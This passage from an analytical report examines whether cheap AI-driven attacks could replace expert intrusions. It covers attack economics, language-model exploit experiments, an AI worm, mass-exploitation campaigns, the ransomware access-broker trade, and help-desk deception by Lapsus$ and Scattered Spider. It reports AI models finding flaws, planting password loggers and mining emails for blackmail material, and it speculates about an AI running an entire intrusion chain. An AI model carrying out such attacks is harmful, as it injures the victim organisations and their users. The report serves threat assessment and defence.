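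Otherwise the attacker has to guess who is a viable target from clues such as where people live or work. The rarer viable targets are, the stronger the clues have to be, so the attacker misses a larger share of them. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack brings in nine times what an attack costs. The most profitable strategy reaches 82% of viable targets when one person in ten is viable, but only 34% when one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. At lower densities, a tenfold drop can cut it by a factor of a thousand.

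Better clues would help, but an attacker needs many past victims to learn which clues work, and one in this position has hardly any. Herley suggests that the scammers of the title solve this problem by telling an absurd story. Sensible people ignore it, so the scammers spend their time only on the few who might believe it.

Herley's analysis covers attackers who want to make a profit. An AI that wants one particular system might value it so highly that cost hardly matters, and it may already know which organisation has it. The difficulty of finding profitable victims would then give that organisation little protection. The AI would still have to get past the defences, and Lohn's models apply to that step.

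### If tailoring becomes cheap

Language models could change this calculation by researching each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and learning to exploit it. Human attackers usually have to do much of the same work to understand a program whether it has a thousand users or a million, so they concentrate on popular programs. They also treat all victims alike, for instance by encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom, because studying each one would take too long.

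A model that reduced both costs would make obscure programs worth attacking and let the attacker treat each victim differently. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks could then be both broad and deep, a combination that human labour has almost always made too expensive. They tested parts of this idea:

- They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for flaws in 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported possible flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them serious. The search cost $270.
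- They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. It correctly identified one who was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Processing the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars.
- They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of five different kinds of web server that they had set up themselves. It changed the login code on all five so that it would record users' passwords, though it failed to restart one of them.
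- They had the same model operate the website of a large bank from inside a logged-in session and order a transfer of $500, at a cost of $3. A researcher passed its commands to the browser by hand. The bank's real site asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, so the attack would not have worked as it stood.

Three of these tests start once the attacker has access to the victim's data, server or account. They are evidence that a model can cheaply adapt what it does after a break-in, which bears on Herley's problem of turning access into money, but they don't show that it can break into a defended organisation. Only the browser extension test involved finding new flaws, and the model couldn't turn them into working attacks.

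Carlini and colleagues also admitted that several of the attacks were still too expensive to be worthwhile. The extension search cost $90 for each serious flaw it found, and the flaws were in programs that almost nobody uses. They expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini was over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords in the Enron emails. Their view that models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws became out of date a year later, with Mythos Preview's results.

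Zhuo and colleagues build on this argument to claim that agents can succeed without being experts. They ran no experiments but collected other researchers' results, in which the best agents scored 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on a test of real flaws in web applications. Only five months later, Kassianik and colleagues reported 94.1% on Cybench. Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objection that attackers will avoid unreliable agents because real operations demand stealth and discipline. They reply that the first phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money.

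Guan and colleagues' worm is a more direct test of tailoring, because it had to work out a separate attack for each machine it reached. On average, it took control in 52% of attempts on machines with published flaws, for which it could often adapt an existing exploit. On machines with more general weaknesses, such as bad settings or badly written web pages, it succeeded in 55% of attempts without a ready-made exploit. When given the public advisories, it also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts using flaws published after the model's training ended. A small model running on one chip could therefore do work for each victim that Herley had assumed would need a person.

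The remaining disagreement is over how much a failed attack hurts the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that an unreliable model is good enough for crime, because if 10% of attacks fail on flaws that the model imagined, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is right for a thief with many potential victims. At a hardened target, each failure may also alert the defenders, a risk these experiments did not measure because nobody was guarding the machines.

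## Counting what mass exploitation campaigns reached

Guan and colleagues' worm ran on a network where every machine had at least one flaw. On the internet, most machines an attacker can reach don't have the flaw they are looking for, and an attacker who does get into one often does nothing more with it. Past campaigns give some idea of how many machines drop out at each step, as long as we count separately the machines attackers could reach, the ones they broke into, and the ones they went on to use.

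### Five levels of reach

1. Systems exposed: machines that run the product and that an attacker can contact over the internet.
2. Systems vulnerable: exposed machines that have the flaw in a form the attack works on.
3. Systems compromised: machines on which an attacker ran commands or from which an attacker took data.
4. Organisations entered further: victims in which the attacker went on from the first machine to others.
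5. Organisations seriously harmed: victims that lost money, secrets or the ability to operate, on a scale that mattered to them.

The later levels are harder to observe. Researchers can count exposed systems by scanning the internet. Telling which ones are vulnerable is harder, because a version number doesn't always show whether the owner has applied a fix. To count compromised systems, researchers have to find traces such as a web shell, a small program that an intruder leaves on a web server to send it commands later. Only investigators and victims know about the last two levels, and many victims keep quiet, so the known cases are a minimum and a missing figure doesn't mean there were no cases.

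News reports often use "affected" for any of these levels. They also quote the number of attempts, which doesn't measure reach, since one scanner can make 100,000 attempts without getting into any system.

### Five campaigns from 2021 to 2025

Such figures can vary widely, as they did for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Microsoft published patches for four zero-days on March 2. Using data from the security firm RiskIQ, Microsoft counted nearly 400,000 Exchange servers on the internet on March 1, and 82,000 still unpatched on March 12. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that attackers had hacked at least 30,000 organisations in the US. ESET, a Slovak security firm, found web shells on more than 5,000 servers, but it could see only part of the internet. In July the British government said over 250,000 servers had been affected, without specifying what had happened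 to them.

Important victims included Norway's parliament, which said that the intruders had taken data, and the European Banking Authority, which took its email offline and then found no sign of theft. Skilled people did the early work. The security firm Volexity traced the first attacks to January, when intruders were quietly stealing email from a few chosen targets. The mass phase began only in the last days before the patches, and ESET counted at least ten hacking groups using the flaws, most of them spies. Nobody has published a count of how many web shells the attackers came back to use, and the FBI later deleted hundreds of the shells left on US servers.

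Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in a logging component used in thousands of other programs. CISA officials estimated that hundreds of millions of devices contained it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. The board was surprised that attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It also warned that no authoritative source tracked exploitation, so its finding partly reflected missing data. Four months later, CISA described how hackers working for the Iranian government had used Log4Shell to enter a federal agency. They had moved to its domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole network, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The burden of defending against Log4Shell was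 easier to measure, with one federal department reporting that it spent 33,000 hours on its response.

The criminal gang Cl0p gained more from attacking many targets at once. In May 2023 it used a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The security firm Rapid7 counted about 2,500 MOVEit servers on the internet. Emsisoft, another security firm, eventually listed over 2,700 organisations that had data stolen, affecting more than 90 million people. The victims outnumbered the servers because payroll firms and other contractors used MOVEit on behalf of many clients. Victims included Shell, the BBC and parts of the US Department of Energy.

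In most cases, Cl0p took only the files on the transfer server. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, said the intruders were not using their access to get deeper into networks or to steal particular high-value information. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, estimated that Cl0p might earn $75 million to $100 million, mostly from a handful of victims who paid very large ransoms. The gang could skip lateral movement because its victims had already gathered valuable files on an internet-facing server. It still needed a good exploit, and investigators at Kroll found signs that Cl0p had been experimenting with MOVEit since 2021.

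In July 2025, attackers exploited the ToolShell flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, found over 9,000 exposed servers. Eye Security, a Dutch firm, found about 400 compromised servers at nearly 150 organisations. One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. Its parent, the Department of Energy, said the attack affected a very small number of systems, and Bloomberg reported no known loss of classified information. Microsoft identified three groups based in China among the attackers. Two were established espionage groups, and the third went on to deploy ransomware.

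ToolShell is good evidence that a broad campaign can get a foothold in almost any kind of organisation, including one that most people would consider among the hardest to breach. But access to a SharePoint server is far short of access to a nuclear weapon, and no public evidence shows that the intruders got any further.

React2Shell, a flaw in the popular website-building toolkit React, was published on December 3, 2025. Shadowserver first counted about 77,000 vulnerable internet addresses, then 165,000 three days later because it had improved its scan. Microsoft found several hundred compromised machines. Beelzebub, a security firm, got into one group's control server, where the attackers' own statistics listed 59,000 servers compromised in under two days. That count may be too high, because the group had no reason to keep careful records for outsiders and was also using an older flaw. Microsoft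 sees only machines that run its security software, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two counts. After breaking in, attackers mostly did routine things such as mining cryptocurrency, collecting passwords and installing backdoors.

### PHP2Shell in October 2026

The widest campaign of 2026 with usable figures began on October 21, when two flaws were disclosed in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) lists 22.6 million exposed systems as potentially affected. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million were still unpatched two weeks after the patches came out. Patching can't have increased the number of vulnerable servers, so the two counts must rest on different methods.

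Attackers tried the flaws at once. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours and millions by the next day, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives a rough success rate. By October 28, the firm's decoy servers, some of them deliberately vulnerable, had received 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, and two had succeeded, both from the same address. By the next day GreyNoise had seen at least six successes, as Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

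The flaws could still be exploited. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a Perplexity researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys he had set up to be easy targets, and that the security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary, heavily used servers. It also quotes Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, who warned that many attempts, one working exploit and a successful mass attack are "three different things". Most attackers apparently lacked a good exploit. Sending a broken one to a million servers is an extreme case of correlated attempts.

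One group did have a good exploit. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes files that the Israeli security firm recovered from a suspected Chinese operation. The files allow an unusually complete count, which The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) sets out step by step. The attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls of one make whose administration pages faced the internet. About 5,000 of them returned their version number when scanned. The attacker narrowed these to the 240 in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version, and gained full control of 25. The attacker then did further work on three of the 25, which were in a network affiliated with the US government, and gained lasting access to the system that manages that network's user accounts.

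The attack therefore succeeded against about 10% of the chosen targets but 0.13% of the exposed firewalls, and much of the difference came from the attacker's choice of countries and versions. Other reports give slightly different totals. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 firewalls, and *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports two government-affiliated servers instead of three.

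The order of work matters more than these discrepancies. The attacker first developed a custom exploit in a test environment, added a second flaw because PHP2Shell alone did not give full control of the firewall, and only then ran the exploit automatically against the list. About 40 custom scripts handled the later stages. Dream found the coding agent Claude Code on the attacker's server, along with an AI hacking platform set up to use Chinese models, and the style of the scripts suggests that AI helped write them. This evidence does not establish how much of the work a person directed. Either way, the operation involved in-depth work before and after the broad step, which covered only 240 machines.

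Earlier in the year, a campaign against FortiGate firewalls had taken over more devices, though from a much smaller number of exposed ones. PHP2Shell also disrupted Japanese banks and airlines that had not been breached, because they took services offline as a precaution.

| Campaign | Exposed | Vulnerable | Compromised | Entered further | Seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Nearly 400,000 servers | 82,000 ten days after the patches | At least 30,000 US organisations (press estimate) | Unknown | Unknown |
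| Log4Shell, 2021 | Unknown | Hundreds of millions of devices (rough estimate) | Unknown | At least one federal agency | Unknown; no major infrastructure attack known by July 2022 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | About 2,500 servers | Unknown | Servers unknown; over 2,700 organisations lost data | Unknown, apparently few | Unknown; a handful paid very large ransoms |
| ToolShell, 2025 | Over 9,000 servers | Unknown | About 400 servers | Unknown | Unknown |
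| React2Shell, 2025 | Unknown | 165,000 addresses | Several hundred machines, or 59,000 by one group's own count | Unknown | Unknown |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | 22.6 million systems | Nearly 30 million without the update after two weeks | At least 24 or 25 firewalls | At least one organisation | Unknown |

The two right-hand columns matter most for judging whether many shallow attacks can replace a few expert intrusions, and they are nearly empty. They may be missing cases, because espionage victims often never find out they were breached. But the deeper intrusions that became public mostly involved state hackers or established gangs, who would have been dangerous even without a mass campaign.

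### Worms that spread without direction

In all these campaigns, someone could at least choose whom to attack or which victims to follow up. Whoever releases a worm gives up most of that control. WannaCry, which the US and British governments attributed to North Korea, spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Europol estimated over 200,000 victims in 150 countries. The worm encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, but it used a few fixed payment addresses, so its operators could hardly tell who had paid. They collected about $140,000, less than a dollar per victim.

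The harm was real but had little to do with what the operators wanted. England's National Health Service found that WannaCry disrupted 80 of its 236 hospital trusts. It infected 34 of them, and the other 46 had disruption because they had shut systems down or lost contact with infected partners.

NotPetya followed a month later and had a clearer target. Its makers, whom the same governments identified as Russian military hackers, put it into an update of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by combining the same leaked exploit with passwords it found in each computer's memory, and it reached company networks far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The worm also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which its makers presumably did not want to attack.

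NotPetya moved laterally without a human operator and got deep into several of the world's largest companies, which is a serious counterexample to the idea that only skilled people can get past the first machine. But destroying everything in reach is one of the few goals that don't require understanding what a machine is for. An AI worm that could examine each machine and choose its next step accordingly might overcome this limit. Guan and colleagues' worm adapted its attacks to each machine, but nobody has tested whether it could identify how valuable a real company's machines were.

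### Reaching many victims through one supplier

An attacker can also reach many organisations by breaking into something they all use. The best-documented case is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors large computer networks. Russian intelligence officers got into the system that builds Orion and added a backdoor to its updates in early 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the backdoored updates. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks, then sent its operators the name of the network it was on, and the operators picked which networks to pursue.

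According to the White House, the intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds later estimated that fewer than 100 of its customers had been hacked through the backdoor. By either count, they followed up on well under 1% of the installations. The chosen victims included the Treasury, the Justice Department and Microsoft, and the intruders read officials' email for months. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack. Whatever the true number, there is little doubt that skilled people did the later work by hand.

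SolarWinds is more accurately described as one deep intrusion that produced 18,000 footholds, followed by about a hundred more deep intrusions, though it is sometimes cited as a success for breadth. Labour and the risk of discovery probably limited the number of follow-up intrusions, so AI agents as skilled as the attackers' engineers could have carried out many more.

The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025 had a similar start. Intruders had been in the code repository of Salesloft, a sales software company, since at least that spring. From there they got into Drift, the company's chat product, and stole the tokens it used to read customers' data in Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. In about ten days they used these tokens against more than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate, including the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

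The thieves exported records in bulk and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had used them. The thieves took data from security companies without breaking into those companies' own networks. The attack worked on hundreds of companies, but it failed at Okta, another security company, because a simple setting limited its Salesforce account to connections from approved addresses.

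The Shai-Hulud worm was self-spreading code that moved through a software supply chain. It got into packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript components that programmers build into their own software. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole the developer's credentials and used them to infect any packages the developer maintained. In two waves, in September and November 2025, it infected more than a thousand packages with monthly downloads in the hundreds of millions, according to Swiss NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2025/2* (2026). The download figure measures exposure. It includes repeated downloads by automated systems, and most downloads would have been of clean versions.

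Shai-Hulud published much of what it stole in public repositories, where any attacker could copy it. Trust Wallet, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, believes thieves got the key for publishing its browser extension this way. In December they used the key to release a version that stole about $8.5 million from its users. The thieves still had to recognise the key's value, write a convincing malicious extension and publish it.

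### How quickly attackers use new flaws

For years, the first attempts to exploit a flaw have come soon after its disclosure, and sometimes before it. Cloudflare found a Log4Shell attempt from nine days before the flaw became public. Constantin reports that Amazon saw attackers probing for PHP2Shell four days before disclosure.

The first success can take much longer. On GreyNoise's decoys, it came more than six days after the PHP flaws were published, although Dream's attacker was faster. Owners who hear that attackers are using a flaw "within minutes" may therefore have more time than they think, though they can't know in advance which flaws will be hard to exploit. Many owners also don't make good use of the time they have. Swiss NCSC reports that Akira, the leading ransomware in Switzerland, benefited in 2025 from SonicWall devices whose owners had not completed the fixes for a 2024 flaw.

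Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026). Monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled over the same eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740, partly because AI was finding more of them. CISA counted over 67,000 new flaws by late September, so Google's count suggests that attackers had exploited roughly one in 500.

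The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers exploiting dangerous known flaws faster. They suspect that attackers find it easier to have AI identify a patched flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch than to look for new zero-days. One group was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. The same foothold led to very different outcomes depending on the group, as some stole data and others only mined cryptocurrency.

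Zero-days have increased too. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. One month doesn't establish a trend, but 22 is nearly a quarter of the total for all of 2025, which was an ordinary year by Charrier and colleagues' earlier counts. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it on a wide scale, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

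AI has also made it easy to produce exploits that don't work. Markovic reports that after the PHP patches, defenders faced a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". Bad exploits also waste attackers' time. During React2Shell, Amazon watched one attacker spend nearly an hour trying to get a public exploit to work against a single decoy. Until somebody releases a working exploit, defenders who judge the danger by the number of attempts or published exploits will often overestimate it. Once one is released, mediocre attackers have it within hours, and the number of vulnerable machines matters a great deal.

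## Following a foothold inward: access brokers and specialists

Ransomware gangs leave better records than spies do of what happens after a break-in. Many gangs buy footholds from other criminals, and these sales leave advertisements, payments and court files to count. Most gangs copy a victim's files before encrypting them, so they can also threaten to publish the copies on a "leak site".

### Who does what

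The cheapest goods in this trade are logins stolen by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from infected computers. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found median prices of $5 and $7 in two markets for such logins. Initial access brokers sell something more useful, a foothold inside an organisation, which they obtain by exploiting flaws or using stolen passwords. The security firm Intel 471 identified 368 active brokers in a year, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*.

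Many of the buyers are affiliates, criminals who carry out the rest of the intrusion using a gang's ransomware. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the Conti gang, describes affiliates raising their privileges and moving through the victim's network. The gang's operators, typically on salaries, write the malware, recruit people and run the payment and leak sites. The developers take a share of each ransom, which was 20% at the Nefilim gang, according to the Department of Justice. Affiliates don't have to invent their own methods. *Inside LockBit* (2025), based on another gang's leaked database, describes them following guidance from the core developers or manuals.

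Gangs can also operate without brokers. Mandiant saw one group hand access to another in only 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

### One company, two groups of intruders

Cisco Talos' *Introducing ToyMaker, an initial access broker* reconstructs a 2023 attack on a critical infrastructure company. The broker, whom Talos calls ToyMaker, usually gets in through a known vulnerability in an unpatched server. In this attack, ToyMaker listed the compromised machine's users, created a new account and copied the machine's memory to extract passwords. Two days later ToyMaker installed a backdoor, then did nothing for three weeks. Talos saw no attempt to steal the company's data or find its most valuable systems.

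Then an affiliate of the Cactus ransomware gang logged in with passwords that ToyMaker had stolen. The affiliate scanned the network immediately, spread through it on days two and three, and was packing up sensitive files by day four. It installed remote-control programs on day eight. On day 12 it took the last steps before encryption, creating accounts for deploying the ransomware and deleting the copies that Windows keeps for restoring files.

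Talos saw the hand-over but not the deal behind it. Kivilevich (2021), in *All Access Pass*, traces a visible sale. On January 16, 2021, a broker offered access to Gyrodata, a US company that supplies technology to the energy industry. The broker sold it two days later, probably to an affiliate of the DarkSide gang, which named Gyrodata as a victim on February 20.

Both attacks took about a month from foothold to extortion. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found the same interval across the whole market in its analysis of payment records, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Ransom payments and leak-site posts rise in the 30 days after a day when brokers earn unusually large sums.

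ToyMaker would have done much the same work at any company with an unpatched server, whereas Cactus spent 12 days on this company's own network. But many of the affiliate's tools were ordinary administration programs, and gangs have manuals for this stage. Criminals can evidently teach each other the skills needed for a deep intrusion into an ordinary company.

According to Kutscher, the median time between first access and hand-over to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Brokers now often install the second group's malware during the first infection, so the 22 seconds measure how soon that group can start work. It must still take control of the network after that. Like Mandiant's median time before discovery, the figure covers only intrusions that the firm investigated.

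### What footholds cost

Recent price estimates differ enormously. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) reports an average asking price of $113,275 across 530 sale threads on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Much of the increase comes from DarkForums, which Rapid7 had not covered before and where prices are far higher than elsewhere. On RAMP, an invitation-only forum, the average was almost $6,400. According to Darkweb IQ figures cited by Chainalysis, the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

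A few expensive listings can distort any of these averages. Kivilevich found an average price of $5,400 but a median of $1,000 across over 1,000 listings from July 2020 to June 2021. In late 2024, 39% of offers were still priced between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*.

The common offers in Rapid7's sample were mostly logins for services that let staff work remotely, such as remote desktops (21%) and virtual private networks (13%). The price depends heavily on what the login can do. A company usually manages its computers and accounts together as a "domain", and a domain administrator can control nearly all of them. Among the offers that stated a privilege level, 43% were for an ordinary domain user and 32% for a domain administrator. Kivilevich found that administrator access cost at least ten times as much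 as user access.

The victims whose access was for sale had average revenues of $3.2 billion, or about $440 million on RAMP alone. Brokers look these figures up and have a reason to choose high ones. Government bodies made up 14% of the offers, the largest share of any sector, but the most common type of access was a login to an administration panel, which may control no more than a website. Two accounts posted 79% of the RAMP threads, so the sample also depends on a few sellers.

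Nobody seems to have published a recent figure for the share of listings that sell. Kivilevich's estimate was 25%, and KELA's *$1 Million is Just the Beginning* gives at least 14% for the last quarter of 2020. Both figures rely on brokers announcing their sales. Successful brokers often move to private deals with regular customers, and ZeroFox, another security firm, thinks this explains why public listings declined between early 2025 and early 2026.

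The private trade must be large. Cyjax's *Initial access broker market 2024 in review* calculates that the year's public listings would have brought in $6.3 million if all had sold at their minimum prices. Chainalysis traced about $14 million to brokers in 2025 and says the total was about the same in 2024. A listing that appears unsold may have sold privately, or the broker may have used the foothold, so it is hard to be sure that most footholds go unused.

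### From foothold to payment

The table follows one year's footholds through the chain. Only the first number is a count.

| Stage | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Footholds offered privately in 2025 | 8,873 | Darkweb IQ's monthly counts, added up |
| Sold | About 2,200 | Estimate: 25%, from public listings in 2020–21 |
| Turned into control of the domain | About 1,100 | Assumption: half of those sold |
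| Ending in a ransom payment | About 310 | Estimate: 28%, Chainalysis's figure for the share of ransoms paid in 2025 |

On these numbers, about 3.5% of footholds end in payment. The assumption about domain control is the weakest, because no published study measures that step. If 14% of footholds sold and 20% of those led to control, about 70 would end in payment. If half sold and 80% of those led to control, about 1,000 would. The calculation also assumes that every buyer wants to extort money, although some are spies and others are brokers who resell the access.

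Even the count of 8,873 footholds is probably too low. If all of them had sold at the 2023 average price, brokers would have received $12.7 million, less than the amount Chainalysis traced.

One broker's court case gives a small check on the last step. Aleksei Volkov supplied access to the Yanluowang ransomware group in 2021 and 2022. According to CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks*, prosecutors listed attacks on seven US businesses, with total demands of $24 million. Two of the seven (29%) paid, for a combined $1.5 million. That rate is very close to the estimate in the table, but seven cases can't prove much and prosecutors tend to pick attacks they can document. Volkov helped in dozens of attacks, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*.

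### What the prices say about skill

Ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, 58 times what access brokers received. This suggests that getting from a foothold to a ransom is the scarcer and better-paid skill, but the ratio exaggerates the difference because it includes ransoms from attacks that didn't start with a broker's access. Only 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases began with access from an earlier compromise. If such cases brought in the same share of the money, the ratio would be about 18.

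Brokers can also take a percentage instead of a flat fee. Volkov received more than $256,000, or about 17% of the two ransoms, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Estimates of the gangs' income are uncertain too. TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a Rapid7 estimate of $529 million for that quarter. That growth rate implies that the gangs made nearly half of what Chainalysis traced for all of 2025 in the first quarter of that year.

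Whatever the right ratio, the gangs' share covers the ransomware, the negotiations, the laundering and the risk of arrest as well as moving through networks. The tenfold price of administrator access is better evidence that buyers will pay more for deeper access, because the same sellers offer both administrator and lower-level access. Yet nearly a third of the offers that stated privileges claimed administrator access, so many brokers can apparently get it themselves or happen to land on a machine that provides it.

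The trade also shows how many shallow break-ins can lead to deeper ones. Nefilim's affiliates preferred companies in the US, Canada and Australia with more than $100 million in annual revenue. They looked up a company's net worth and size after getting unauthorised access to it. This largely avoids Herley's problem of finding victims worth the effort, since the affiliates only had to research companies they already had access to.

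The market is little help to an attacker who needs one specific target, though. A buyer who wants access to any large manufacturer will probably find it for sale before long, but the organisations that keep brokers out are the least likely to be listed.

Disruption is a much better fit, because an attacker who only wants to stop companies working doesn't need them to pay. In the table, that attacker would succeed with about 1,100 footholds instead of 310. The damage can also far exceed any ransom. Chainalysis cites an estimate of £1.9 billion for the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

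### If one system did every job

An AI that could do all these jobs would not need a market, so it would not have to find buyers, trust partners or share ransoms. It could also use footholds that people ignore. Suppose following up a foothold takes $20,000 of skilled labour and has a 14% chance of ending in payment, the table's figure for footholds that have sold. The work is then worthwhile only if the expected ransom is above about $143,000. If an AI could do the same work for $200, the threshold would fall to about $1,400. The median ransom payment in 2025 was just under $60,000, so many victims that a human crew should skip would become profitable.

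Even if the AI used all 8,873 footholds and took control of the domain every time, only about 2,500 would end in payment, eight times as many as before. Any further gain would require more footholds or more victims willing to pay. The extra footholds would also be the ones buyers had passed over, which Darkweb IQ describes as "cheap but operationally constrained".

Criminals may already be seeing diminishing returns. Gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but total payments fell by 8%, so income per claimed victim fell by almost 40%. That drop may shrink as Chainalysis traces more payments, and some gangs inflate their claims by reposting old victims. But better backups and detection also let more victims refuse to pay, and cheaper intrusions don't change that.

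There is little evidence that AI has taken over the middle of the chain. Darkweb IQ attributes the glut of footholds partly to "AI-assisted tooling", without saying how much. Arete, an incident-response firm, told Chainalysis that some gangs now analyse stolen data to make more specific threats, but it doesn't say whether they use AI to do it. Kutscher describes a clearer case, a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT that looks for AI tools on the victim's machine and gives them ready-made prompts to search for configuration files. Even so, Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

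The best demonstration of lateral movement is still Guan and colleagues' worm, which had no defenders to avoid. The scripts in the PHP2Shell operation suggest that attackers are also automating this stage on real networks, though it is unknown how much humans directed the work. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, Claude did most of the work, but the operators apparently still handed the access they had gained to other teams.

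## How low-skill groups entered large companies: Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider

Yanluowang, the ransomware group that Volkov supplied, reportedly had ties to members of Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers based mainly in Britain and Brazil. Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers. In about a year it attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, including some with large security budgets. Scattered Spider, an English-speaking group with similar methods, later disrupted casinos and retailers. If groups like these could get into major firms, technical depth may matter less than the opposing view assumes.

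Much of what is known about Lapsus$ comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, though some known victims refused to take part. Because the hackers moved between groups, the Board also studied similar attackers and did not try to prove which group carried out each attack.

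### Getting in by asking

Most large companies require proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to the employee's phone. The attackers often got past this by deceiving or paying someone. They phoned help desks, posed as employees and had the staff reset those employees' logins. They got phone companies to move a victim's number to a SIM card they controlled, so the codes came to them. Some sent an employee one login prompt after another, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one.

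They also bought stolen passwords and recruited insiders. Lapsus$ offered phone carrier staff up to $20,000 a week to transfer phone numbers, and the Board heard of shop workers doing it for $500 to $1,000. When the attackers exploited software flaws, patches already existed, and researchers saw no zero-days.

According to the FBI and CISA's advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), the group had moved from broad phishing to targeted deception, often over several calls. In the first calls, the attackers learned how a company's help desk resets passwords. In later ones, they gathered the details the help desk would ask for about a particular employee, and only then did they request the reset. The help desk might also transfer the employee's second proof of identity to the attacker's device. Persuading one member of staff could therefore make two defences fail together, which Lohn's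 calculations assume doesn't happen.

### What Lapsus$ took

In January 2022 an intruder took over the computer of a support contractor who worked for Okta through an outsourcing firm. Okta manages logins for thousands of other companies, and the Board believes these customers were the real targets. Okta later said the intruder had controlled the machine for 25 minutes and looked at two customers' accounts.

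Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from the chipmaker Nvidia and published about 150 gigabytes of it. The published files included two code-signing certificates, which prove that a program comes from its stated maker. Criminals later used them to disguise malware. The group demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its products, but Nvidia did not do so.

Lapsus$ took about 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 Microsoft projects. The group boasted about the break-in while it was still under way, and Microsoft's staff cut off its access.

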